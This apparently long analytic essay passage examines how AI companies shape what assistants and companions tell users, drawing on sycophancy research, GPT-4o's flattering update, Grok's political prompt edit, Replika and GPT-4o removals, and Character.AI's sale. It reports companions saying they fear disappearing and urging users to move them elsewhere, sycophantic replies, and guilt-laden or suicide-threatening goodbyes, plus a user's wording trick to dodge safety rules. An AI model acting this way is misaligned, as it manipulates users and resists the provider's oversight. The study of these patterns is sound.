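A flattering AI seems to pose no danger of shifting users' opinions in the same direction, because it reinforces whatever each user already thinks. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) cites research in which sycophantic chatbots endorsed users' beliefs and opinions almost 50% more often than other people did. In the debates that *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025) studied, the AI models moved 1.2 points towards the other side on a five-point scale. The human participants moved only 0.12 points more than people who had read fixed statements, a difference that was not statistically significant. On that evidence, users influence the AI more than it influences them, although the AI's change in position ends with the conversation.

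Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, directly tested whether flattery pushes people's decisions further apart. About 1,500 Americans faced decisions such as how much to invest, how much to give to a stranger, or whether to support a policy that would raise both incomes and prices. They first said which way they were leaning on each. Some then talked to an AI for about three minutes before choosing, while others chose without it.

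The AI was sycophantic, in that it was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the user's leaning. Yet it drew the two sides' choices closer together by 0.22 standard deviations, about a fifth of the original gap, probably because even a flattering answer contained some considerations the user had overlooked. Of 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% had predicted that the two sides would move further apart. Users also became more accurate on questions with a correct answer.

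When Conlon and Schwardmann told the AI to be even more sycophantic, the two sides no longer moved closer together, but they did not move further apart. Flattery therefore pushes people apart, but in an ordinary assistant the useful information outweighs this effect. Participants also found the more flattering version less useful and less enjoyable. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that current assistants may already be about as flattering as users want.

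These results might not carry over to AI companions. When a woman tells her companion about a quarrel with her sister, she is its only source on what happened, so it has fewer overlooked facts to offer than an assistant that explains how an investment works. The participants' conversations were also short and mostly about unfamiliar problems. The effect may be weaker on entrenched political issues. Conlon and Schwardmann cite a study of four highly polarised issues in which standard models had no effect on people's attitudes. Hewitt and colleagues found no sign that conversations with AI brought Republicans and Democrats closer together.

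Opinions can also converge without shifting in a common direction. If supporters and opponents of a policy move towards the middle by the same amount, the average stays the same. In a simulation reported in *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics* (2026), a model instructed to be neutral pulled groups of like-minded people towards more balanced views. Such a model would move a left-wing group to the right and a right-wing group to the left. The effect on the national average would depend on where the model placed the middle.

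Conversely, an AI can push people apart and still move the average. Suppose half of a population supports a policy at 70 points and the other half opposes it at 30. After months of flattery from the AI, the supporters have risen to 74 and the opponents have fallen to 28. The two sides are six points further apart, but the average has also risen from 50 to 51, because the AI encouraged the supporters more than the opponents. The average would have stayed at 50 only if both sides had moved by the same amount.

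Tsirtsis and colleagues asked Grok, the model on the social network X, to explain 39 pro-choice and 39 pro-life posts, using the instructions X had published for its feature that explains posts. Grok supported the writer's position in 35% of its statements about the pro-choice posts and in more than half of its statements about the pro-life posts. The researchers traced the difference to one of the four guidelines in X's instructions.

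Even-handed flattery could still affect society, because a single mechanism would be entrenching millions of different opinions. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) models an AI that has learned a user's past values and keeps pulling the user back towards them. Such an AI would not favour any party, but people would change their minds less often, and society might be slower to accept a good new argument. People could also become harder for the AI's provider to steer. In the earlier example, if people gave their own starting view 40% of the weight instead of 20%, and gave their peers' views that much less, the public would end up only 11% of the way to a fixed AI's position.

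An AI that reinforces each user's existing views does not shift its users' opinions together. But one company still decides how readily the system agrees with people, and that decision affects all of them. If the company made its assistant less flattering, millions of users would probably become a little more open to opposing views, without the company choosing which views they end up with.

A provider might also have persuasive power that it does not use. The shifts that Hewitt and colleagues measured were modest compared with those in experiments where researchers told the model to persuade, which suggests that an ordinary assistant does not use all of its persuasive ability. The premise requires only that someone could steer changes in users' opinions in a common direction, so a flattering companion can satisfy it without having moved public opinion at all. Any measurement of the companion's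 present influence would hold only until the provider changed the model or its instructions.

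## Who controls what the AI system says to its users

The fifth premise is that a few parties set the direction of an AI system's influence, and that users cannot easily leave or object. The first claim is largely true. Companies have changed the manner or political content of an AI system's replies to very large numbers of people within days, in one case with a single edit. But they do not always foresee the result, and people sometimes make changes without permission.

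A provider may have control over what its AI companion says but not use it, and it can also affect users by accident. For example, a provider that could make its companion praise a political candidate has that control even if it never does so. If it writes the praise into the system prompt, it is using its control deliberately. If it only trains the companion to be friendlier, and the companion then starts agreeing with users' conspiracy theories, the provider has caused an effect it didn't intend.

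### From training to advertising

| Point of control | Who normally decides | Who else can affect it |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The model's developer | Users collectively, through their ratings |
| System prompt | The company that runs the app | Any employee or intruder who can edit it |
| Persona | The user, or whoever wrote the character | The company, through its filters and rules |
| Memory | The company that runs the app | The user, through what they disclose or delete |
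| Model version | The company that runs the app | The developer, by withdrawing a version |
| Advertising | The company that runs the app | Advertisers, through what they will pay for |

Training gives a model the habits that appear in every conversation. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how ChatGPT's models are trained. A model first learns from example answers written by people or other models. It then writes its own replies, reward signals score them, and training makes replies like the high-scoring ones more likely. Some signals measure whether an answer is correct or safe, and others measure whether users like it. OpenAI's staff choose the signals and how much each one counts, and the company decides whether to release the result. In the year after it launched GPT-4o in May 2024, OpenAI released five major updates focused on the model's personality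 and helpfulness.

Lange notes that the parts of one AI companion sometimes come from different companies. An app maker that rents its model inherits the training decisions of the model's developer, as does every other app maker that uses the same model.

A system prompt is much quicker to change than the model itself, because changing it doesn't require retraining. It also gives one person the most influence, since a few added sentences reach every conversation. An intruder with the right password would have the same power as the staff until somebody noticed.

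Control over the persona is more widely shared. Character.AI users can write characters and publish them for others, as Giella explains in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*. Someone who confides in a "therapist" there may be talking to a character that a stranger wrote, though the company's model generates the replies and its filters restrict them. Character.AI tightened those filters in 2023 and 2024. According to Lange, characters that people had talked to for months then became evasive or dropped their roles.

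Users supply the content of an AI's memory, but the company that runs the app decides what the software saves, which notes it shows the model, and which model version to use. The company may also store more than users realise. Character.AI linked each chat to the user's profile and IP address, and to risk scores for users it had flagged, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users' Private Chats* (2026).

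Advertisers can pay to appear beside a conversation, to target people based on what they have told the AI, or to have the AI recommend a product. Only a paid recommendation changes what the AI tells the user, although targeting also exploits what the user has confided. In January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would test adverts in ChatGPT, labelled and separate from the answers. Advertisers can't influence the answers as long as OpenAI maintains that separation. But a company that earns money from adverts still has a reason to make conversations longer, even if no advertiser asks it to.

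Investors and governments usually act less directly. Investors can replace executives or sell the company, which matters more than any single instruction. Governments can ban a product, attach conditions to it or privately pressure its provider.

### Habits that nobody chose

Some of what an AI system tells people reflects no decision by anyone. For example, probably nobody at Google planned Gemma's bias against atheism. Changing one trait can also change another, as when Kirk and colleagues' steering vector for warmth increased sycophancy.

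Providers therefore have less precise control than the table might suggest. Lange argues that this does not weaken their power much, because a provider can set the limits on the model's replies, and change them whenever it likes, without determining each reply. He is right about tendencies the provider knows of, but a tendency that nobody has noticed can influence millions of people without anyone directing it.

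### Lange's argument about revision power

The philosopher Lange argues that something is wrong with this arrangement even if the provider never abuses it. He begins with three conditions that friendships and other two-party relationships normally meet. What each person contributes comes from that person, not from an outsider's specifications. No outsider can decide at will how either treats the other, and no outsider can replace one of them while the relationship officially carries on.

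These conditions are necessary for such a relationship but do not guarantee a good one. People can easily meet them. Lange points out that even a morning chat with a barista meets them, because a manager can set the barista's hours and uniform but not their personality.

An AI companion fails all three. The provider specifies its tone and limits, so its warmth comes from the company's design decisions. A friend's character also has outside causes, such as her upbringing, but by now it is her own and it holds up under pressure. The steered models that Kirk and colleagues studied also kept their manner under pressure from users, but the researchers could change it by altering one number. A provider can also install a new model overnight, and the new model inherits the old conversations. Lange writes that when a doctor retires, the patient begins a new relationship with the next one. When a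 provider replaces the model, the user of an AI companion continues the old relationship with a different model.

Lange calls the provider's power "constitutive control". The provider determines how the AI behaves, can change that behavior without the AI's consent or resistance, and can end the AI. An employer or a therapist may influence how a person behaves, but nobody has all three powers over someone's human friend. The provider has revision power because it holds this control from outside the conversation. When Replika's companions turned cold after an update in 2023, users could complain to the companions, but the company had made the change.

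Lange next argues that people who deliberately lead others to rely on them owe those others something, even without a promise. Lange imagines a financial adviser who follows her firm's playbook and wins a client's trust over months of personal attention. The firm has obligations to the client even though it never formally promised anything. Providers likewise design companions to produce trust and reliance, and benefit from both. But they keep a power that prevents the relationship from being what it appears to be. Lange concludes that designing such a product is wrong "pro tanto", meaning that there is a serious reason against it which other considerations could outweigh.

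He describes three consequences for users. The AI companion expresses commitment, but nobody in the conversation is bound by it. The user reveals her weaknesses, but a company outside the conversation decides how the companion will treat them. If a change to the companion hurts her, nobody in the conversation can answer for it or make amends.

A nanny can have a real relationship with a child even though the parents set her duties and can dismiss her. Lange answers this apparent counterexample by arguing that parents control her job but not her temperament. They can ask her to be stricter about bedtime, but if they dislike her manner they must hire someone else. The distinction is sound, although it is less clear in some jobs. A call centre can script every sentence and dismiss anyone who departs from the script, but its workers can still refuse to read out a lie, or tell a newspaper about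 it. A model may also refuse an instruction, but the provider can retrain it until it complies.

Lange's other test comes from Edmond Rostand's play *Cyrano de Bergerac*, in which Cyrano hides beneath a balcony and tells Christian what to say to woo Roxane. Lange argues that telling Roxane the truth would not solve the problem, because she could not hold Christian responsible for words that were not his, and could not reach Cyrano by speaking to Christian. In the same way, a company can disclose in its terms of service that it controls a user's companion, but this gives the user no way to challenge the company in the conversation where their trust was formed.

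The argument is weakest on whether the provider is answerable to users. Once Roxane knows about Cyrano, she can call down to him. Lange would reply that Cyrano still stands outside the relationship she thought she had, which is true. But that reply makes the provider unanswerable inside the conversation almost by definition, and it leaves open whether the provider has to answer somewhere else. The people who wanted GPT-4o back complained to OpenAI, not to ChatGPT, and got it back for a while. For the concentration of influence, the important question is whether anyone can hold the provider to account at all.

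Disclosure may also do more to limit influence than to remedy the wrong that Lange describes. A user who learns that a hotel chain paid for a recommendation can discount it. A general warning that the system may change is much less useful, because she still does not know when or how it has changed.

No company can update or shut down a companion that runs on the user's own computer. Lange accepts that no revision power exists if the user controls everything that makes the companion what it is. But if the companion runs on Meta's Llama, Meta's training still shapes what it tells the user, and a million people who downloaded the same version would have companions with the same leanings. Meta could not redirect the companions before an election or for a new advertiser.

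Lange argues that memory and a warm, attentive manner lead people to expect loyalty from an AI companion even when they know it is software. This is his reply to the objection that adults who buy a companion know it is a product and have therefore accepted the company's control. He also distinguishes companions from novels, because a novel does not build a two-way relationship with its reader, even though novelists have complete control over characters that readers love.

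The appeal to consumer choice still partly answers his moral conclusion, since a person who expects updates and enjoys the companion anyway is not obviously wronged by an update. It is a weaker answer to the worry about influence. Someone who pays for a companion has not agreed to hidden instructions about an election, and cannot consent for everyone else affected by millions of such purchases.

Lange applies a weaker version of the argument to general-purpose assistants. Providers may not have designed these assistants for companionship, but they take on some responsibility if they can foresee that use and permit it. OpenAI could foresee it by May 2025, when it wrote that people were using ChatGPT for "deeply personal advice," which it had not seen as much a year earlier.

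### GPT-4o's flattering update

About 500 million people a week were using ChatGPT when OpenAI updated GPT-4o on 24 and 25 April 2025, according to a company statement that Longterm Wiki preserves. The new version flattered users, and OpenAI found that it also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company's published rules for its models explicitly discouraged such behaviour.

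OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favor agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main signal that had kept flattery in check. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. OpenAI also found that memory made the flattery worse in some cases, but it had no evidence of a general effect.

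The warning signs before the launch were weak. The update did well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of OpenAI's release tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update without announcing it prominently because it expected the change to be subtle.

Late on Sunday 27 April, the company edited the system prompt, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the earlier model, which took about 24 hours.

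OpenAI clearly had control, since it changed the model's manner for a huge number of people and then changed it back. It does not seem to have wanted the flattery, but it chose to reward replies that users approved of and released the model despite its testers' doubts, so the accident followed from deliberate choices. Users also helped to shape the model through millions of ratings, although they did not press the thumbs-up button to make ChatGPT more flattering.

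The account comes from OpenAI and covers the model's behaviour, not how much users' beliefs changed. The episode is therefore good evidence that a provider can alter millions of conversations at once, but weak evidence that it can move opinions in a direction it chooses.

### Grok's political instructions

A change to Grok the following month had a clear political direction. Grok is run by Elon Musk's company xAI and answers public posts on X. On 14 May 2025 it began replying to innocuous questions with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa, a conspiracy theory that white people there are victims of genocide. In a statement quoted by Gizmodo, xAI said someone had made an unauthorised change to the bot's prompt at about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time. According to the statement, which IT-Online also reproduces, the change "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political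 topic".

Engadget reported in *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* that the person who made the change had bypassed xAI's review process. xAI did not name that person. It promised to check edits more strictly, have a team monitor Grok's answers around the clock, and publish its system prompts. It had also blamed an unauthorised change in February, when Grok briefly censored sources that accused Musk and Donald Trump of spreading misinformation.

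Whoever edited Grok's prompt deliberately changed what it told users. They probably did not intend Grok to bring up South Africa in unrelated conversations, because that is how people noticed the edit. An instruction that applied only to questions about South Africa would have been harder to detect. Grok's replies on X were also public, so users could compare them. People who talk to an AI companion in private see only their own conversations.

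If xAI's explanation is correct, one person acting without permission was able to put a political message into a system used by millions. If it is not, someone with authority put the message there. Both possibilities support the premise that a few people can influence what the system tells its users, but they differ on who holds that power. Outsiders could not tell from the company's statement which was true.

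Other answers were also hard to trace to a cause. When Grok questioned the historical consensus on how many people died in the Holocaust, xAI did not at first clarify whether the 14 May prompt edit was responsible, according to The Decoder (2025). The Decoder also reported that xAI reversed further prompt changes later that year, after Grok gave racist responses. Companies can therefore change a chatbot's political answers by editing its prompt, but they don't always get the result they want. Publishing the prompt helps outsiders see these instructions, as it did when Tsirtsis and colleagues examined Grok's tilt on abortion, but it does not show what the company rewarded in training.

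### The sale of Character.AI

Control over an AI system can also pass to a new owner. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, while losing $8 million to $9 million a month. On 2 December it named Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC as the winning bidder for its platform. The sale covers the brand, apps, AI models, and users' accounts and chats, as The News International reported in *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026).

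The terms changed several times in the weeks before the auction result:

| | Earlier | As of early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Price of the platform | $10 million opening bid | $24.7 million in cash, or over $32 million with other consideration |
| Buyer's backer | Undisclosed | Octave, a New York investment firm |
| Accounts of under-18s | Among the data on offer | Left out, according to Character.AI |
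| Attorneys general involved | 40, setting conditions | 42, objecting to the sale |
| Court hearing | 3 and 4 December | 7 and 8 December |

The sale will not be final unless the bankruptcy judge, Brendan Shannon, approves it. The company expects to complete it around 31 December, according to the Character.AI Team's *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026).

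The number of people affected is uncertain. Character.AI's own records showed more than 21.6 million US accounts, according to a Kentucky complaint described in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). Some accounts may be inactive, and one person can open several. The same report puts monthly active users at more than 20 million. About 2.1 million of the US accounts belonged to people who had registered as minors. Excluding those accounts might not remove every child's conversations, because some children may have registered as adults.

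On 14 October, 39 states and the District of Columbia told the court that any buyer would have to meet nine conditions. *Character.ai faces 40 attorneys general over who can buy its users' chats* (Rijo, 2026) lists several of them. The buyer would need effective age checks and would have to remove characters that pose as therapists, doctors or lawyers. It could train models on chats only as far as users had agreed, and it would have to apply a user's refusal of targeted advertising to the whole account, not just to one device. The standard sale contract that Character.ai filed on 5 November contained none of the nine conditions (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*).

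Forty-two attorneys general then objected on 23 November. The Illinois Attorney General warned that the terms proposed at the time would have let the buyer disregard Character.AI's privacy policy, refuse users' requests to delete chats, and resell the data. *Character.ai users' chats face a $10m sale to Smirks and Pangs* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the buyer would also receive the company's accounts with advertising networks. The Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, told the judge that advertising firms and data brokers could exploit what people had told "therapist" characters, according to Rijo's *What the therapist bot heard* (2026).

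The Character.AI Team denies that this is a sale to a data buyer. It says Smirks and Pangs will keep the platform running and that the chats are moving so that users can continue their conversations. That may well be true, but the company could also use the chats in other ways if the final contract and the judge's order allow it. According to a statement by North Carolina's attorney general, reported in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026), the court has also ordered an independent privacy ombudsman to review any sale of user data.

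Users did not choose the new owner, and for a time they could not have known who it was. Smirks and Pangs was formed on 13 November, a day before Character.AI selected it to open the bidding. The company tried to keep its backer secret until the judge made disclosure a condition, according to *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026).

The cash price is a little over one dollar per US account, or about three months of the company's recent losses. Disney is paying almost as much, $20 million, for a licence to some of the technology without the app or the chats. Buyers evidently did not put a high value on millions of personal relationships with a service that loses money every month. Control over what an AI companion tells its users can therefore be bought cheaply, even if the service is expensive to run.

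The states are concerned about what an owner could do, though there is no evidence that Octave wants to change what the characters tell people about politics or anything else. Character.AI had voluntarily restricted minors' access to some features, and a future purchaser could reverse that, as the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) points out. Unless the court forbids it, the new owner could also rewrite the characters' instructions on its first day, and users would still see the same names and old conversations.

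## Whether users can leave or push back

A user who dislikes a provider's changes to her AI companion can stop using it or complain. The economist Albert Hirschman called these responses exit and voice in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). Either can restrain a company, which loses money when customers leave and learns what they dislike when they complain. The second half of the fifth premise, that users of AI systems can't easily do either, is too strong. Since 2023, users have complained loudly and have sometimes got their way for a while. Leaving is hard, but many people manage it. The more serious weakness of both restraints is that people only leave or complain over changes they notice.

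### What it costs to leave

Hirschman added that loyalty "holds exit at bay and activates voice" (quoted in *Effective Voice*, 2020). When quality declines, loyal customers stay longer than indifferent ones and complain more. Someone attached to an AI companion behaves like a loyal customer, although the loyalty is to the companion and may not extend to the company.

A person who asks ChatGPT for recipes can switch to Gemini in a minute, but someone who has confided in an AI companion for two years would leave behind their conversations, the notes the software saved about them and a conversational style they know well. They could copy the old conversations into another company's product, though its model would still reply differently.

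Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, found these losses in posts on X by people who wanted OpenAI to keep GPT-4o. Of the posts that gave a reason, 37% mentioned trust or the continuity of a relationship, 28% said that no other model could adequately replace it, and 11% mentioned personal support or a shared history. An AI model sorted the posts, and Wu's checks on its accuracy are still preliminary.

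The loss would be large for the most attached users. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 101 Replika users, who felt closer to their Replika than to a close friend but less close than to a family member. Another 120 users expected to mourn their Replika more than a favourite app, car or game character, but less than a pet. Both groups came from online communities of Replika fans, so typical users are probably less attached.

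A user gains from moving only if

value of the alternative − cost of moving > value of the changed companion

If the two products were equally good before the change, the provider can make its companion worse without giving her a reason to leave, until the decline outweighs what she would lose by moving. The recipe user would lose almost nothing, so the provider has almost no leeway. It has the most leeway with the people who are most strongly attached, who may also be the easiest to influence.

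### Replika's removal of erotic role-play

On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could access sexual content. It gave the company 20 days to comply or face a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover. Replika tightened its age checks and removed erotic role-play, a paid feature, for users everywhere, so companions that had flirted with them began replying "let's change the subject".

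De Freitas and colleagues compared 12,793 posts in Replika's Reddit communities from before and after that date:

| Posts | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| All posts, per day | 93 | 374 |
| Negative posts, per day | 23 | 141 |
| Posts mentioning a refund, in total | 3 | 321 |
| Posts mentioning mental health problems, in total | 4 | 63 |

The share of negative posts rose much more than in the same weeks of 2022 or after another Replika update that June, so the removal of the feature is the most likely cause. The researchers also read 100 posts that their software had labelled as sad. In 60 of them the writer was sad about changes to the companion, and 40 described it as lost altogether. People who post in such forums are unusually committed. Even after the change, fewer than 1% of posts mentioned mental health problems.

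On 24 March, seven weeks after the order, Replika's owner Luka let people who had joined before 1 February return to the earlier version, but did not give later users that choice. The company had yielded first to a regulator and then to its existing customers. Those customers had some financial leverage, since a subscription cost $19.99 a month or $299.99 for life. Lifetime subscribers could not hurt the company by cancelling, which may be one reason so many people wrote about refunds. But Luka also had its own reasons to bring back a feature that people paid for, so the protest may have pushed it to do something it already wanted to do.

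De Freitas and colleagues then tested whether offering users a return to the old version of their companion helps. They asked 320 users of AI companions to imagine that an update had made their companion cold. Those who could return to the old version expected to mourn less (39 points out of 100) than those who could not (51). The figure was 8 when the companion had not changed and there was no such offer.

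Another of their experiments borrowed its scenario from the film *Her*. Users imagined an update that let their companion talk to more than 8,000 other people at once, roughly as AI companions already do, and love more than 600 of them. They rated the new version as more capable, but rated how much they would mourn the old one at 40 points, compared with 14 among people whose companion had stayed the same.

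### The removal, return and retirement of GPT-4o

OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, with no regulator involved. Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days OpenAI restored the old model as an option. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examines 1,482 English-language posts from the first nine days. About 27% expressed attachment to the model, and 13% described depending on it for work or other tasks.

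Lai argues that users who saw their companion as inseparable from OpenAI's model couldn't take it elsewhere even in principle, so all they could do was complain. One such user wrote of a persona, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Many also objected to having no say. Of the 31 posts that used words such as "forced" or "imposed", 16 demanded rights or a choice, compared with about 15% of the other posts. Thirty-one posts are too few for a firm conclusion, but the difference suggests that the way OpenAI made the change added to the anger.

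The users' victory was limited. In late September, the head of ChatGPT confirmed that the system could override a user's choice of model in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation, so someone who had selected GPT-4o could still get a reply from GPT-5. OpenAI announced on 29 January 2026 that it would retire GPT-4o, and did so on 13 February.

Wu collected 61,846 posts from August 2025 to March 2026 and found that the protest peaked around the retirement, which OpenAI carried out anyway. The company had given way to a smaller protest in August, perhaps because it had removed GPT-4o without warning in the week it launched a new flagship. By February users had had six more months with GPT-4o and two weeks' notice. OpenAI had also described GPT-5 as less likely to encourage unhealthy emotional reliance, which gave it a safety reason for the retirement. Neither Lai nor Wu studied how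 the company reached its decisions, so these explanations are guesses.

The protesters were also few. Wu's posts came from 6,270 accounts when ChatGPT had about 900 million weekly users, or about seven accounts per million users. Even if each account represented a hundred people who agreed but didn't post, they would make up less than 0.1% of users. A company could lose that many customers without much harm to its business, though it may still dislike the publicity.

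Complaints achieve even less when a company closes a service or bars a whole group from it. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan et al., 2026) describes Jaime Banks's study of 58 users of Soulmate, an AI companion whose developer shut it down. Many described the shutdown as a death, and many tried to recreate their companion on another platform. Character.AI barred under-18s from open-ended chat in late 2025, after a 14-year-old user's suicide led to legal and regulatory pressure. Some of those who lost access were very distressed.

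Do and colleagues compiled 30 such disruptions on 19 platforms. In the related Reddit communities, expressions of anxiety, stress, grief and suicidal feelings rose as soon as the change took effect. Several of these reactions were stronger when the change removed more of what had sustained the relationship. Unless users had lost access altogether, the researchers included a change only if it had provoked a documented negative reaction, so their list can't be used to estimate how often providers alter a companion without anyone objecting.

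### Replies that discourage people from leaving

Some AI companions make it harder to end even a single conversation. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested six apps by sending each 200 goodbyes after a short chat. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies used guilt, curiosity or some other emotional pressure to keep the user talking. The share was 59% on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.AI and 13.5% on Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on well-being and belongs to a public benefit corporation, never did this, so providers can evidently build companions without these tactics.

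Many users close an app without saying goodbye. In three other sets of conversations, people said goodbye between 11.5% and 23.2% of the time. If users of the five apps say goodbye as often, they would receive a manipulative reply in roughly 4% to 9% of conversations.

In one experiment, 1,161 American adults chatted with an AI companion for 15 minutes and then said goodbye. The companion gave one of six replies, and participants could then leave or continue. A separate group of 1,137 people read a similar exchange and rated how likely they would be to quit the app.

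| Reply to the goodbye | Time spent afterwards | Messages sent | Intention to quit, from 0 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary farewell | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| It has one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| It grabs the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| It demands an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| The user is leaving too soon | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
| It exists only for the user | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |

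All five manipulative replies kept people in the conversation longer. Curiosity explained much of the effect of the "one more thing" reply, while anger led people to answer the others. People did not stay because they enjoyed the replies. In three-quarters of a sample of 250 conversations that continued, the participant repeated that they wanted to leave.

Grabbing and pleading, the crudest tactics, made people much more inclined to quit, so a company that relied on them would risk losing customers. Promising one more thing kept people chatting longest but made them no more likely to quit than an ordinary farewell did, so the risk of losing customers would not deter companies from using the most effective tactic. The delay was only about 80 seconds with an unfamiliar chatbot, though, and delaying the end of a chat is much easier than keeping someone from ending a relationship.

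*Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026) examined relationships that had lasted months or years, drawing on interviews with 16 young adults who had dated an AI companion, 13 of whom also shared parts of their chats. When one woman tried to break up with a Character.AI companion that had become possessive, it told her it would kill itself if she left. Another participant had decided to delete Replika, but the companion's farewell made her doubt the decision. A third tried to give up Kindroid but went back because the animated characters seemed lifelike. A fourth found that arguments with her companion quickly used up her free messages, so she had to pay to make up with it.

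Chen and Hiniker conclude that these products are designed to keep their users. Their interviews show what the companions did, but not what the companies intended. For example, another user had written the character that threatened suicide, basing it on a mentally ill character in a book, though Character.AI's model generated the threat and its filters didn't block it. The woman left anyway, and six of the 16 relationships had ended by the time of the study. These proportions can't be generalized to all users, because the study had few participants and the researchers found some of them through their public posts.

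### How users keep a companion after a change

Users have found several ways to preserve a companion that has been altered, rather than stay with the new version or give it up. In *Large Language Lovers*, Lee, Bo and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 people in relationships with general-purpose assistants, mostly ChatGPT, surveyed 43, and analysed 41,867 posts and comments from a Reddit community for people with AI partners. They found that changes to the model rarely ended a relationship.

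In case they needed to restore their companion, many people saved milestones, past discussions and descriptions of its character in Google Docs or note-taking software, often with the companion's help. After an update, they repeated familiar phrases to bring back its old manner. One interviewee wrote "glow" instead of "love" to avoid triggering ChatGPT's safety rules.

Others moved the persona to Claude, Grok, Gemini or Mistral's Le Chat by copying over its instructions and their records. One ran the companion using a model on their own computer. The copies were close but imperfect. An interviewee who had moved a companion to Grok found that it said the same things as before but was "maybe a little less poetic".

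Lai found few such moves, and Wu found that only 2.3% of posts were mainly about alternatives. But the posts Lai studied covered only nine days and came from a campaign to keep a model, so they likely undercount people who had given up on it. Lee and colleagues collected their data two to four months after GPT-5 appeared, when users had more time to experiment. They recruited from communities that share advice on preserving companions, so their sample probably overstates how many people can preserve one. Moving also takes patience and some technical skill, and users who have kept no records may have little to move.

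The companions often encouraged the move. Several interviewees described an AI partner on ChatGPT that urged them to take it elsewhere or said it was afraid of disappearing. OpenAI is unlikely to have wanted its own product to send customers to a competitor, so attachment to a persona does not automatically work in the provider's favour.

Leaving in this way limits what one company can do to a user, but it does less to reduce the concentration of influence. Most of the interviewees who moved went to another large provider, whose model may shift opinions in much the same way, as *DeliberationBench* suggested.

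### Protest as a restraint, and as a defence of the provider

These episodes can be read as evidence that users restrain providers. Luka restored a feature and OpenAI restored a model, and when OpenAI permanently retired GPT-4o, it gave the notice it had failed to give in August. A provider that expects a protest has a reason to avoid sudden changes to a companion's character, whatever its motive for making them.

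Attachment may create a group of people who will defend a product against anyone who tries to change it. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports a researcher's warning that attachment is a safety problem because a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement. About a fifth of the #keep4o posts that made a demand opposed OpenAI's interventions in the model's behaviour, including its safety measures. Replika's users wanted the company to restore something it had removed under pressure from a regulator. If a government proposed strict limits on AI companions, a provider might find millions of users willing to campaign against them.

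So far, the protesters have mostly directed their anger at the provider. Among the posts in Wu's sample that made demands, the most common demand, at 46%, was for OpenAI to explain itself and take responsibility. These users were loyal to GPT-4o and distrusted the company that ran it. But a company can still benefit from this kind of loyalty when its interests match its users', as Luka's did over a paid feature.

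Both readings apply only to changes that users notice and dislike. *Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships* (2026) proposes that people experience an update as a loss when it disrupts several of the features they recognise the companion by. If so, a provider could keep the name, the jokes and the memories, shift the companion's view of a tax or a candidate, and meet no resistance. Users might welcome some such changes. The people who tried GPT-4o's flattering update before its release seemed to like it, and one of Lee and colleagues' interviewees credited a companion with a change as large as leaving a religion. So while the protests are good evidence that users defend a companion's personality, they give very little reason to think users would resist its influence on them.

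No existing study separates the two readings, because both predict a protest when a provider takes away something users love. They differ on what would happen if an outside authority openly required the change. Users who mainly want to restrain providers might accept it, or blame the company for making it necessary. Users who mainly want to protect their companion would blame the authority and might side with the company. Replika came close to this test, but according to De Freitas and colleagues, many of its users were unsure why the change had happened. Character.AI may provide a better test, because the states have asked that any buyer remove characters that pose as therapists. If the court agrees, the people who confide in those characters will know that the states asked for the removal.

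## How the influence could be measured

An AI system could change its users' opinions without anyone protesting. To detect this, researchers would have to compare outcomes with and without the system, as persuasion trials do, but across a whole population. No published study appears to have done this, but several have measured parts of the influence.

### Reach, depth, effect and correlation

An AI system's influence on society depends on how many people use it, how deeply they rely on it, how much it changes each of them, and how far those changes run in the same direction. A simple formula connects most of these:

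shift in average opinion = share of people reached × average change per user

Multiplying the share of adults who use an assistant by the average change in their opinions gives an estimate of how far it shifts public opinion. The average has to count movement towards one side as positive and towards the other as negative. Suppose an assistant reaches 40% of adults and moves each of them by 5 points out of 100, with 55% moving towards a policy and 45% away from it. The average change per user is 0.5 points, so public opinion shifts by 0.2 points. If every user had moved towards the policy, it would have shifted by 2 points. The estimate leaves out any effect users then have on their friends' opinions.

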